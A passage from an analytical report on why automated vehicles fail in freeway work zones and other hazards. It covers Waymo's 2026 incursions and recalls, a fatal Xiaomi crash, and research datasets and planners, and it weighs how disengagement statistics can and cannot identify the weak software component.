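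The company also points to its crash record, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles. Few of those miles can have been in closed freeway lanes, so the record is weak evidence about the danger there. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a broader objection in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). He said Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles were driven by a system that no longer exists.

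Koopman argued after the June recall that Waymo's quick fix for work zones was its third to fail, following those for flooded roads and stopped school buses. In all three cases, he argues, Waymo said it had dealt with the problem and kept operating, saw more incidents, and issued a recall only after prominent news stories. He thinks Waymo should have stopped and investigated after the first incident on 11 April, and he doubts that any company can keep track of every road hazard in real time.

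The April events support him. Waymo put cars back on freeways after restrictions and operational changes, and seven of them drove into closed lanes within a month.

His point about publicity is weaker, and he acknowledges that correlation is not causation. The committee restricted freeway driving on 19 May, one day after the Bay Area events and the same day Slade's post appeared, so press coverage probably did not force that decision. Waymo says it notified regulators and filed the recall voluntarily. The recall came after the coverage, but a recall that followed a few weeks of ordinary investigation would have too.

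Haste is a less likely explanation for the November failure, in which three cars entered a closure. Waymo had taken four weeks to start installing the June update, kept its cars off the freeways in the meantime and had its Safety Board review the problem.

Koopman also asked why these fixes are so hard to get right and whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning is to blame, but he gave no evidence that it is. If it is, the ranking of hazards may be spread through a trained network, and engineers could not simply raise a penalty from 70 to 150. They would have to retrain the network on more examples of closed lanes and then check that its behaviour in other situations had not changed.

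Another of his explanations is that the cars often do not recognise unfamiliar situations, and so do not ask for help. This would limit the June update, which slows the car only when it suspects a work zone. Sandy Karp, a Waymo spokesperson, replied in the same New York Times article that such "edge cases" were becoming less frequent as the company expanded, but the article gives no figures.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says that some situations are edge cases for automated vehicles without being unusual for transport. Freeway roadworks fit that description. A company cannot reasonably treat them as surprises, although the exact arrangement of cones on a given night may be new.

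### Other makers, and a fatal crash in China

Other companies besides Waymo have this problem. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), whose *Dash2Sim* project turns dashcam videos of work zones into driving simulations, call work zones a persistent failure mode for commercial driving systems. The cases they cite include a Cruise robotaxi that got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco in 2023. Fresh concrete is flat and free of obstacles, so a system that looks for clear, level ground could easily mistake it for road.

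Nobody died in these events, but three university students died on the night of 29 March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete divider at roadworks on an expressway in Tongling, in China's Anhui province. The car was travelling at 116 km/h with Xiaomi's driver assistance system, Navigate on Autopilot, switched on, according to Caixin Global (2025). Carscoops reports that barriers had closed off a lane ahead.

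According to Xiaomi data reported in KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, the system warned of an obstacle, the driver took over within a second, and about three seconds later the car hit the divider at 97 km/h.

If those times are right, the car was about 120 metres from the divider when the warning came, which left just enough road for an almost perfect response. A driver who braked at 7 metres per second squared after exactly one second would have stopped in 106 metres. With another half-second of delay, the car would have needed 122 metres and hit the divider. The actual driver, who had to take over in the dark, slowed the car by only 19 km/h, an average of 1.8 metres per second squared.

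Fortune (2025) reports that the car had also issued alerts earlier in the drive because the driver was apparently not holding the wheel, so inattention may have contributed. But the system was steering the car towards a barrier at 116 km/h, and the released timeline does not show whether the system had recognised the closure before it detected the obstacle. It could have slowed or changed lanes much earlier if it had recognised the closure, but the concrete may have been the first part of the work zone it responded to.

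The account of those seconds is based on Xiaomi's own data. Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* reports that the company gave the data to the police and that Tongling set up a special team to investigate. Within three weeks China had banned the terms "smart" and "autonomous driving" from car advertisements, according to a Reuters report that Ghosh and colleagues cite. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) links the crash to stricter safety rules for driver assistance, which regulators were finalising by July 2025.

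## Work zones: why they are hard, and what tests show

Work zones disrupt several things that automated driving systems rely on. When a road crew closes a freeway lane with a few signs and a line of cones, the map still shows the lane as open. Old lane lines may remain visible beside temporary ones, the cones mark an edge that no paint or kerb confirms, and a worker with a hand-held sign can overrule a green light. Researchers have shown that training on images of roadworks makes software much better at detecting cones and signs. But detection is only part of the problem, because planners that receive the position of every cone directly still drive badly.

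### One closed lane at 65 mph

Suppose a crew closes the right-hand lane of a US freeway for the night, using a diagonal line of cones to move traffic left. By the usual US formula, a diagonal across a 3.7-metre lane at 65 mph is 238 metres long, with a cone about every 20 metres. That makes 13 cones, each 30 centimetres further into the lane than the one before.

An automated car is in that lane, 100 metres before the first cone. With a front camera like the one in the speed-limit example, a cone 70 centimetres high is 13 pixels tall at that distance, and the whole diagonal line of cones spans 43 of the image's 3,840 pixels of width. The cones look like a small cluster, and the perception system has to determine that they form a line crossing the lane instead of running beside it.

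The line of cones reaches the car's path about 60 metres after the first cone, so the car has 160 metres, or five and a half seconds. A lane change with three seconds of signalling takes eight seconds. The car therefore has to start moving over in response to the warning signs, which usually begin almost a mile earlier, or because its map lists the closure. If it misses the signs and the map doesn't list the closure, it has to brake or cut in.

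A driving system that treats each cone as a separate obstacle may look for a way between them. Past the diagonal row of cones, those along the closed lane usually stand about 40 metres apart. To drive through one of those gaps at 65 mph, a car would need a sideways acceleration of about 7 metres per second squared, close to the limit of its tyres. At 35 mph it would need only 2, no harsher than a brisk lane change. A car can therefore get through the gaps once it slows down for the closure. That fits the account of the Waymo that swerved through cones in May 2026 and then accelerated to highway speed.

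Automated driving systems can also group cones incorrectly. Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *WZPlanner* that an older method, which draws the smallest outline around a group of cones, can join cones on opposite sides of an open lane. The outline then covers the lane, and the car stops when it should have driven through.

Next, the stack has to weigh the cones against the map. Suppose it assumes that any mapped lane has a 1 in 500 chance of being closed, and that it is 100 times as likely to detect a cone in a closed lane as in an open one. It may detect one in an open lane because cones fall off lorries and detectors make mistakes. After one detection, the chance that the lane is closed is 17%. After a second, it is 95% if the two detections are independent. If both come from the stripes on the back of one trailer, the second adds almost no evidence.

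Lane lines in a work zone may mislead the car. If the crew moves a lane 1.2 metres to the left and the old lines still show, a car that centres itself between the old lines will be about 30 centimetres over the new right-hand line. Colour helps distinguish new lines from old only if the software knows the local rules. In Germany, yellow temporary lines take precedence over the white ones, whereas in the United States a yellow line normally separates opposing traffic.

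The path planner then has to choose a route that the map may not allow. Sahu and colleagues describe an earlier system that switched between following the map, following lane lines and following the edge of the work zone. Its rules were easy to inspect, but it depended on recognising which of the three situations it was in.

On smaller roads, a worker may control traffic through a single open lane with a paddle marked "Stop" on one side and "Slow" on the other. The car has to wait until the worker turns the paddle and the oncoming traffic has passed, which may take much longer than the few seconds that a path planner looks ahead.

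The layout of a work zone also changes as work progresses. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) recorded the same German motorway site by day and by night, about a week apart, and the layout had changed slightly in between. A map made on the first drive would have been out of date on the second.

### Training on images of roadworks

Most collections of driving images contain very few work zones. Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *ROADWork*, searched nearly 45 million frames of road footage and kept 5,078, or about one in 9,000. They added images from their own drives and other collections, and the dataset now has 9,650 labelled images and 4,375 thirty-second videos, mostly from about 5,000 work zones in 18 US cities. The labels cover 15 kinds of object, such as cones, workers and arrow boards, and 360 different sign texts. Some signs are relevant only to vehicles with a particular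 destination, such as "Burger King Closed During Construction".

The researchers measured detection by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding every object, outlining it closely and raising few false alarms. Two general models, trained mostly on everyday images to detect objects named in a text prompt, scored 2.9 and 4.2. A network trained on ROADWork scored 36.4. It reached 39.0 after the researchers used a tracking model to copy their labels onto neighbouring video frames.

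The scores of 4.2 and 39.0 come from different networks, and the one that scored 39.0 had been trained on the dataset's own categories. The general models may have failed partly because few photo captions mention a "temporary traffic control message board". Even the best network scored much lower on small objects (22.1) than on large ones (55.0), and the cones in the freeway example would count as small until the car was close.

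Training carried over to new places. The researchers used a detector trained on ROADWork to search BDD100K, a large collection of US driving images, for work zones. It found 411 images, and about 85% of its picks were correct. One of the general models found 32, and about half of its picks were correct. In a worldwide collection, the trained detector found roadworks in Europe and Asia, although all its ROADWork training images came from the United States. An image counted as a work zone only if it contained at least three roadwork objects of two kinds that filled a tenth of the picture. This rule is sensible for searching an archive, but a car that applied it on a freeway would recognise a closure only when the car was almost inside it.

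Signs were harder. A network built to read text in photographs got 13% of the words right on small signs, and 32% when the software first located each sign and enlarged that part of the image. The 2025 version of the paper also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded. On signs of all sizes, they got 12% and 5% of the words right, compared with 56% for the specialised network, partly because they could not locate the text precisely.

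Ghosh and colleagues also trained a network to predict where the human driver went, using a labelled version of the image and the first part of the driver's path. When the labels came from a model trained on ordinary German city streets, 43.7% of the predicted end points lay within half a degree of the true direction, compared with 53.6% when they came from a model trained on ROADWork. Half a degree is 87 centimetres at 100 metres, about the room a car has on each side in a freeway lane. On sharply curving paths, the version with ROADWork labels was this accurate only 38.4% of the time. Across all paths, about 7% of its end points were more than 5 degrees off, which at 50 metres is more than a lane's width.

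### Planners that know where every cone is

Better detection alone is not enough, because the driving system must also respond correctly to the cones it detects. The Dash2Sim project tested whether systems do this by rebuilding the ROADWork videos as simulations, which Ghosh and colleagues call ROADWork4D.

Video from a single moving camera doesn't show the true size of a scene, so the software gets the scale by matching each video with street-level photographs taken at known positions. It reconstructed 4,244 of the 4,375 videos. In a check on drives with recorded positions, it reconstructed every drive with the photographs but only 43% without them. The reconstructions have the right shape and size, but in the check they were 3 to 9 metres, or one or two lane widths, from their true place on the map.

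The researchers selected scenes by replaying the human driver's route in the simulator. The human drivers had all completed their routes without incident, so a low score suggested an error in the reconstruction, the map or the scoring rules. The researchers kept the 2,201 scenes that scored above 90 out of 100 and used 512 of them as the test set.

Each planner drove for 15 seconds per scene. It received the positions of all recovered vehicles, cones and barriers, so it did no detection of its own. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. In the main scoring, only the lanes along the human driver's route counted as drivable, because the cones might have closed the others.

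| Planner | Score | Collisions | Left the drivable area | Score if all mapped lanes count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pluto, learned, with safety rules | 57.5 | 4.7% | 17.8% | 68.8 |
| PDM-Closed, rules only | 53.0 | 2.2% | 27.3% | 57.4 |
| Pluto, learned | 32.7 | 10.5% | 23.4% | 43.0 |
| Diffusion Planner, learned | 24.0 | 51.8% | 30.9% | 30.9 |
| PlanTF, learned | 17.7 | 4.3% | 18.0% | 22.9 |

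The learned planners had trained on a million ordinary driving examples, none of them in work zones. PlanTF avoided collisions mostly by making little progress. The Diffusion Planner kept going and hit something in half the scenes. It still hit something in 35.7% of scenes when the researchers removed all moving traffic, so many of its collisions were with cones, barriers and other fixed objects. Removing traffic raised the best planner's score only from 57.5 to 62.2.

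In a Charlotte scene, the human driver passed a boom lift by moving briefly into the opposing lane. PDM-Closed, which can't change lanes, stopped behind the cones, while the Diffusion Planner and Pluto ended up in the wrong lane. In a Chicago scene, the Diffusion Planner veered into the coned-off area towards a parked truck, PDM-Closed barely moved, and Pluto followed the human's route between the queue and the works. A company that tunes a planner to reduce either incursions or stops in live traffic may get more of the other.

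The strict scoring probably understates the planners' performance, because it penalises any safe route that the human didn't take. The looser scoring probably overstates it, because it allows a planner to use a closed lane as long as it avoids the cones. No planner reached 70 under either scoring method.

Map quality may also explain part of the result. The simulator used OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain. The map showed two lanes on one street where the video showed four. Planners that follow the centre of mapped lanes would struggle there even without roadworks. Testing them on ordinary streets rebuilt from dashcam video in the same way would show how much of the loss comes from roadworks.

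Training on the rebuilt scenes helped, though less in simulation than in a test of predicted paths. PlanTF's simulation score rose to nearly the Diffusion Planner's 24, still less than half of PDM-Closed's. The researchers also trained OneVL, a network that predicts a four-second path from a camera image, on 3,732 scenes. Its average error fell from 1.39 to 0.81 metres, and the sideways part of the error from 31 to 11 centimetres. The path test is open-loop, so it doesn't show whether the car would recover from its own errors. Before this training, the version of OneVL that generates text explanations of its driving often output that nothing needed attention while the car was passing cones.

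### A planner trained mostly in simulation

Sahu and colleagues built the network BoundaryFormer++ for this task. It predicts the lane lines, the edges of the work zone and up to two possible paths, and a left, right or straight command selects the path. Because it predicts the work-zone edge as it would a lane line, it does not have to group individual cones afterwards.

The WorkZonePlan dataset has 149,478 simulated frames and 5,178 real ones, so it is about 97% synthetic. The researchers laid out work zones by hand in the CARLA simulator, following transport authorities' designs, and recorded them under different light and weather. For the closed-loop test, they used 76 layouts in three kinds of weather, for a total of 228 routes. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and other violations.

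On all 228 routes, the new network scored 64.5 with camera and lidar and 62.8 with camera alone. SimLingo, a much larger network that also handles language, scored 60.5, and TransFuser++ scored 26.0. On the 211 routes in the researchers' main comparison, the new network had 47 collisions with lidar and 45 without, compared with 71 for SimLingo.

The lead over SimLingo is weak evidence for the new design. When the researchers allowed for the same layouts recurring in different weather, the difference was 5 points with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 13, so it could be chance. SimLingo completed more routes perfectly, 87 against 76, even though it had no training on WorkZonePlan. Both versions of the new network, including the one described as camera-only, used a separate lidar that slowed the car for obstacles. SimLingo used its own speed control, so the lidar may account for some of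 the collisions the new network avoided.

The clearer gain is in processing speed. The camera version takes 10 milliseconds per image on a single graphics card, while SimLingo takes 727, during which a car at 32 km/h travels 6.5 metres.

The network did much worse in places it had not trained on. The camera version's F1 score for work-zone edges was 0.72 in the two familiar simulated towns and 0.17 in four new ones. In one new town, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.36 when the researchers lowered the confidence needed to count a prediction from 0.30 to 0.03. The network had drawn many edges in roughly the right place but with too little confidence for them to count. A planner that discounts uncertain closures, like the hypothetical one that drove through the cones at 40% confidence, would have ignored them.

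On a real night drive held out of training, the camera version scored 0.99 for the path and 0.51 for the work-zone edge. The path was probably easy to predict without finding the edge, so the 0.99 is a poor guide to how it would do on harder layouts.

### Freeway speed, night work and production cars

None of these closed-loop tests resembles the closures that Waymo's cars failed to handle. The rebuilt dashcam drives cover 724.5 kilometres in 35.2 hours, an average of 21 km/h. WZPlanner's cars had a target speed of 32 km/h. Their speed control does not respond to anything more than 35 metres ahead and is designed to brake gently, so a car going faster than about 41 km/h could not stop in time for an obstacle at that range.

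In WorkIng, Xie and colleagues used six cameras and lidar to record 32 kilometres of real driving at motorway speeds through a construction site where all traffic had to cross to the other carriageway. When they trained only on these recordings, lidar alone gave the best detection at night, and cameras combined with lidar did much better than cameras alone by day and night. Adding simulated work zones to the training data gave the biggest improvement to systems that use cameras, which then outperformed lidar alone.

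These tests cover a single site, and the test clips come from the same stretch of motorway as the training clips. The planning test is open-loop and extends at most two seconds ahead, or 44 metres at 80 km/h. The night recordings contain only two tracked pedestrians, and the researchers left that category out of the night scores, so the results don't measure detection of workers in the dark.

The simulation rebuilt from dashcam footage uses daytime drives in good weather, so it doesn't cover night work. Its simulated vehicles also don't respond to workers directing traffic. WZPlanner's simulator includes stormy nights, but at city speeds.

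All the planners in these tests are research systems. Ghosh and colleagues note in *ROADWork* that data and methods for rare situations such as work zones are often trade secrets. In *Dash2Sim*, they note that nobody has shown whether scores on their benchmark predict performance on the road. A company such as Waymo, whose cars pass thousands of construction zones a day, probably has far more examples than ROADWork and could do much better. But Waymo's 2026 incursions suggest that it could have the same difficulty with layouts.

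### Better models, closure data or readable cones

More training on roadworks has produced the largest measured gains, but mainly in detection. The best planning result came from adding safety rules to Pluto, a learned planner, which raised its score from 32.7 to 57.5 without any work-zone data. This gives companies that rely on one end-to-end network a reason to keep a separate set of safety rules.

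Live closure data changes the estimated chance that a lane is closed before the car detects anything. US road agencies can publish this data in a shared format, the Work Zone Data Exchange. In the freeway example, the car started with a 1 in 500 chance that the lane was closed, and one cone raised it to 17%. Suppose an agency's feed lists the closure, and half of listed closures are in force at any moment because crews start late or finish early. The car then starts at 50%, and one cone raises the chance to 99%. It can also begin to move over before the first warning sign.

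The feed can do harm if the software treats an unlisted lane as proof that the lane is open. If the feed contains 90% of closures, an unlisted lane has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being closed. Seeing one cone raises that chance to 2%, and a second raises it to 67%, whereas a car with no feed would reach 95% after two cones. The car with the feed would be slower to recognise the closures that the agency had missed. Engineers can avoid this by letting the feed raise the estimated chance of a closure but never lower it.

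Three Waymo cars entered a closure in November, but Waymo has not said whether its list of planned closures included that one, so the incident doesn't show whether such data works.

Standardizing cones and signs would help cameras most if differences in appearance were the main difficulty, but the evidence for that is mixed. The United States has national minimum standards for temporary signs and cones, but states and cities add their own rules, and in *ROADWork* a gap of 7.4 points in average precision remained between cities even with methods designed to close it. However, training OneVL on scenes from Los Angeles alone reduced its path errors in 15 of the other 16 cities. Xie and colleagues simulated signs, barriers and lane markings for six regional standards, which may be a cheaper way to handle the variety than changing the equipment on the road.

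Cones could also carry transmitters that report their positions, but a planner would still have to work out which lane the cones close. The planners in the dashcam simulation already had the positions, and the best of them scored 57.5. Ordinary satellite positioning would not help much in identifying the closed lane, because an error of 3 metres is ten times the 30-centimetre step between neighbouring cones in the diagonal.

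A single transmitter on the arrow board at the start of the closure looks more useful. It could transmit that the right-hand lane is closed from that point, which needs far less accuracy and supplies the information the planners lacked. It would also start transmitting when the crew switched the board on, so the car would not be relying on an outdated schedule if the crew set up half an hour early.

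## How to get from a list of failures to a weak component

Better training, closure data and a transmitter on the arrow board would each address a different weakness behind work-zone failures, so an engineer has to know which component is weak before choosing between them. A list of failures isn't enough to identify it. To get from "many failures happen in work zones" to "the planner is weak", an investigator has to establish four claims, each with its own data.

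| Claim | Data it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Work zones are common among the failures | A fair sample of failures, with the setting of each |
| Failures are more frequent in work zones | Miles, hours or encounters, in work zones and elsewhere |
| Work zones cause the extra failures | Drives with and without a work zone that match in light, speed, traffic and software |
| The planner is at fault | Logs of what each component received and produced, and a standard for what it should have produced |

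The video study had only failures to work with, so it could support no more than the top row.

### Common among failures, or frequent on the road

An invented example shows why it matters how many miles the cars drive in each setting. Suppose a fleet records 100 failures, 30 in work zones and 30 at intersections, and drives 2% of its miles in work zones and 30% at intersections. Dividing the share of failures by the share of miles gives 15 for work zones (30% over 2%) and 0.71 for all other driving (70% over 98%), so the cars fail 21 times as often per mile in work zones as elsewhere. The same calculation gives a ratio of 1 for intersections, so they are no harder than the rest of the road, even though they account for as many failures as work zones.

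Comparisons of failure rates also depend on the unit. Suppose that, because cars wait at red lights, intersections account for 10% of the distance driven but 30% of the driving time, and that 30% of failures happen there. Cars then fail at intersections as often as elsewhere per hour, but 3.9 times as often per mile. Both figures are correct, but an engineer comparing two junctions would find the number of failures per crossing more useful than either.

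Failures also have to be equally likely to get onto the list wherever they happen. If people are five times as likely to film or report a failure in a work zone as one elsewhere, the true ratio for work zones in the invented fleet is 4.2, not 21.

Counts of disengagements by road type can mislead without the mileage driven on each type. Baş Kaman and Yücel (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety Through Chaid Modeling*, analysed 17,406 disengagement reports that companies filed with the California DMV for 2021 to 2023. Test drivers started 14,936 of the disengagements, 49% of them on streets, 28% on freeways and just one on a rural road. Baş Kaman and Yücel conclude that streets are among the most challenging places for these systems, and suggest that light traffic and low speeds may explain the low rural count. But they give no mileage by road type, and companies may do very little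 testing on rural roads. Winter had the fewest reports, which they attribute to less testing, and the low rural count may have the same explanation.

Apple filed 9,839 of the reports, or 57%, so the totals depend heavily on where one company sent its cars. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a US Department of Transportation paper by Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), gives the share of disengagements on streets as about 60% in 2022 and 24% in 2023. City streets can't have become that much easier in a year. Some companies stopped testing, others started, and those that stayed may have moved to different roads.

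Waymo's comparison with human drivers avoids this problem because the company knows how many miles its cars drove. But even Waymo has not published its miles by road condition, such as miles through closed freeway lanes.

### A higher rate and its cause

A correctly calculated failure rate can still suggest the wrong cause. Suppose road crews work mostly at night, so that 80% of work-zone miles are driven in the dark, compared with 10% of other miles. Suppose also that the system fails 10 times per 1,000 miles in the dark and once per 1,000 miles in daylight, both inside and outside work zones. Work zones would then have 8.2 failures per 1,000 miles and other roads 1.9. The work-zone rate is more than four times as high only because more of those miles are driven in the dark.

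Comparing night miles in work zones with night miles elsewhere would show whether darkness helps explain the failures, if the records include lighting. Speed and software version need the same comparison, and each one splits the failures into smaller groups. With two kinds of light, two speed ranges and two software versions, 30 work-zone failures average fewer than four per group.

In a simulator, an engineer can avoid that shortage by running the same scene with and without cones, but must first choose which scenes to build. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, based theirs on NHTSA's crash reports. They started with 2,295 crashes, dropped 384 with redacted narratives, and kept only the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce those movements.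 An algorithm sorted these into 20 clusters by road type, vehicle movements, the presence of a work zone and the wording of the narrative, and a language model wrote one test scenario for each.

Of the 235 crashes, 91% happened at intersections, but the filter accounts for some of that. Vehicles turn mostly at intersections, and the filter removed every robotaxi that was standing still when another car hit it. Nine crashes (3.8%) involved a work zone, which Parashar and Fan take as a sign that such crashes are rare. But if work zones made up 2% of the miles, as in the invented fleet, the crash rate per mile there would be about twice the rate elsewhere.

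Four of the 20 simulated scenarios ended in a collision at the first attempt, and all four had cones, including one where the language model had added a work zone by mistake. This suggests that the cones caused the collisions, although the scenarios differed in other ways and the researchers report no rerun without cones. The simulated car used a simple formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and the researchers noticed that it reacted less to cones than to cars. The result therefore applies to that formula and can't be extended to commercial driving systems. The scenarios also aren't reconstructions of real crashes, because the language model changed events that the simulator couldn't reproduce and made up new ones where a narrative contained no useful detail.

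### Thirty disengagements in Munich

To find which component caused a failure, an engineer can replace one component's output with the correct answer and rerun the event. The made-up planner from the Waymo example was 40% confident that a lane was closed. It compared a penalty of 60 points for entering the lane (40% of the full 150) with 80 for braking hard, and drove through the cones. If the engineer replaces the 40% with certainty, the car brakes, which suggests that perception was at fault. If the engineer instead keeps the 40% and raises the full penalty to 250, the penalty for entering becomes 100 and the car also brakes, which suggests that the planner was at fault. The reruns can't show which explanation is right, so someone has to decide how confident the perception system should be about a row of cones at that distance, and what a planner should do about a lane that is probably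 open.

The best public attempt at this kind of analysis comes from the Technical University of Munich. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, drove a Volkswagen van with Level 4 software based on Autoware, an open-source stack, around a fixed suburban route of 9.9 km. The route included city streets, a rural road and a stretch of highway. In 26 rides over four days in September 2025 the van covered 236 km and had 30 disengagements, about one every 8 km. An expert went through the logs of each event and named a primary cause:

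| Cause | Disengagements | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 12 | 40% |
| Planning | 8 | 26.7% |
| Over-cautious safety driver | 6 | 20% |
| Hardware | 3 | 10% |
| Localisation | 1 | 3.3% |

Thirty events are too few to rank the components. If the events were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 23% to 59% for perception and from 12% to 46% for planning. If the two kinds of failure were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time.

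The events were not independent, either. In six of the eight planning cases, the van met stationary vehicles blocking its lane on the last section of the route. The software couldn't tell a parked car from one waiting in a queue, so the van stayed behind them. If that section had been clear during those four days, planning would have accounted for 2 of 24 disengagements, or 8%. These cases also complicate the finding that disengagements happened more often at low speeds, because a van stuck behind a parked car is slow partly as a result of the failure.

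Some of these failures could have been blamed on a different component. In the other two planning cases, another vehicle hid a road user until it was too late for the van to react. In one of them, the van was turning left and a bus hid an oncoming car. The researchers judged that perception had done all it could and blamed the planner for not allowing for hidden traffic. They had switched off the two software modules meant for such situations, because one covered only pedestrians and the other did not work well enough. In eight of the 12 perception cases, the software lost track of an object that was still there. In one, the object was a bus directly ahead, and the planner accelerated towards it. The researchers blamed perception, but a planner designed to allow for lost objects still being there would have waited.

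With the same logs, perception's share of the failures would be 47% if the two hidden-traffic cases counted against it, and 13% if the eight lost objects counted against planning instead of perception.

Seegert and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They note that the severity labels are subjective and that they worked from recorded data without asking the safety drivers why they had stepped in. They also excluded two other rides because they knew the lidar object detection was not working. This is reasonable, but it removes failures that a passenger would have noticed. On the highway, the van's estimated position drifted by about 2 metres, and even with the logs the researchers could not tell whether the sensors had measured wrongly or the software had processed the measurements wrongly.

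Their figure for traffic lights is the most useful because it includes the total number of lights the van met. The van passed 312 of 316 lights (98.7%) without a disengagement. The software mistook a red light for green or unlit three times and failed to detect a green light once. With 13 lights on the route, that error rate still causes a disengagement on about one ride in seven.

### What the California reports call a cause

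California's disengagement reports cover far more driving, but outsiders can't see the logs. The state provides a blank field for the cause, and each company fills it in its own way. According to Khan and colleagues, only 4% of the 14,778 reports for 2022 and 2023 contain a distinct description, and the rest repeat stock phrases. They sorted the 542 distinct descriptions by hand and caution that the resulting labels mostly describe functional insufficiencies, not root causes.

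The labels also overlap. In the scheme, a "lane detection issue" can belong to localisation or perception, and "construction zone" is listed among causes outside the driving system. If a car misreads a row of cones, one analyst may record a perception failure and another a construction zone, so the records mix failed components with the conditions that exposed their weaknesses.

*Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) analysed about 39,000 disengagements over 14 million miles. Its largest category, "operator takeover", describes what the human did but doesn't identify a component. Khan and colleagues summarise an earlier study of reports from 2014 to 2018. That study started with 159,840 disengagements and kept 5,731, mainly because two companies had described about 147,000 of theirs too uniformly to be useful.

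| Records | Largest category | Planning | Perception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, 2014–2018 (5,731 kept) | Planning | 35% | 21% |
| California, 2019–2022 (about 39,000) | Operator takeover, 39% | 17% | 10% |
| California, 2022 (8,216) | Planning | 30% | 21% |
| California, 2023 (6,562) | Prediction, 30% | 9% | 12% |
| Munich, 2025 (30) | Perception | 27% | 40% |

An engineer who used the 2022 reports to decide what to fix would have chosen planning, whose share fell to 9% a year later. Khan and colleagues attribute such shifts partly to companies joining and leaving, and partly to changes in driving, software and wording at the companies that stayed. The pooled figures also reflect the worst performers far more than the best. In Kohanpour and colleagues' data, Toyota, Apple and Mercedes-Benz filed 61% of the disengagements, while Waymo filed less than 3% despite driving about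 two-thirds of the miles.

Sophisticated statistics don't help if the text of the reports is uninformative. Baş Kaman and Yücel trained a decision tree to predict whether the driver or the system had started each disengagement. It was right about 99% of the time, but always guessing the driver would have been right 86% of the time. Five of the companies, which together filed about a fifth of the reports, had never reported a disengagement that the system started, so the company's name was enough to predict the answer for their cars. The tree's accuracy reflects how companies fill in the form much more than which component is weak.

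### Where a failure does the most harm

The component that fails most often isn't necessarily the one to repair first, because some failures are much more dangerous than others. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model for estimating the danger. The modelled car has eight possible states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving faster or slower than 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. It moves between these states at random, at rates taken from recordings of human drivers.

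When a hazard appears, perception may briefly miss it, or the driving policy (the planner and its safety checks) may respond badly. Accidents count as serious at high speed and minor at low speed. Perception was then given the same chance of missing a hazard in each combination of speed and location, one combination at a time. At high speed, the misses did more harm between intersections, while at low speed they did more harm at intersections. Based on these results, a developer should improve perception first for fast driving between intersections, then for fast driving through them, then for slow driving through them, and last for slow driving elsewhere.

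How often each situation occurs in the recordings probably explains much of this ranking. Drivers went directly from steady fast driving to braking 2,870 times between intersections and twice inside one. A developer whose cars drive through a city centre would get different rates and perhaps a different order.

The model's ranking of the two components is less certain. When perception missed one hazard in 1,000, the chance of a serious accident over 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.1%. When perception was perfect but the driving policy failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance was 1.2%. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety depends mostly on the driving policy. But the first failure is measured per hazard and the second per hour, so we can't tell which is larger.

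The perception result also depends on how often an overlooked hazard leads to a crash. Suppose the car meets 50 hazards an hour at high speed. In 9,100 hours it would overlook 455 of them, and a 0.1% chance of a serious accident over that time would mean that only about one overlooked hazard in 450,000 causes a serious accident. If late detection is more dangerous than that, perception matters more. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that such accident rates may be impossible to measure accurately, so they tried ranges of values.

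They say the rates of moving between states can come from recordings of ordinary traffic, and the chance of overlooking a hazard from tests on labelled images. To estimate the chance that a hazard becomes an accident, they suggest that companies count how many hazards did and did not end in a crash. They expect this estimate to have very wide margins of error because crashes are rare.

### Conditions missing from the list of four

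All four settings on the video study's list are features of road layout, but two federal cases from 2026 involve temporary conditions that can occur on any road.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The car detected the water but responded wrongly, so better sensors would not have helped. The recall report gives no cause, but the defect affects higher-speed roads, where stopping in a lane is itself dangerous. The software may therefore have been weighing one hazard against another, as it did in the freeway work zones.

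The second case is NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD in reduced visibility, such as sun glare, fog or dust. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes, and the file, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covered about 2.4 million cars. By March 2026 the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and was looking at six more, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars.

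NHTSA (2026) is examining Tesla's degradation detection system, the software that is supposed to notice when the cameras' view has become too poor and alert the driver in time to respond. NHTSA can investigate in this detail because it can order Tesla to hand over data, and it was still doing so in July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. Tesla's update to the system might have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

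The choice of component depends on what the system is supposed to do. In a Level 2 car, glare weakens the cameras' view and the detector may miss the problem, but the driver is supposed to be watching anyway. A driverless car would have nobody to alert, so the obvious question would be why it kept driving. The investigation also lacks a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling may have led it to under-report low-visibility crashes. If it can't reliably identify those crashes, it will probably also struggle to count the miles its cars drive in low visibility.

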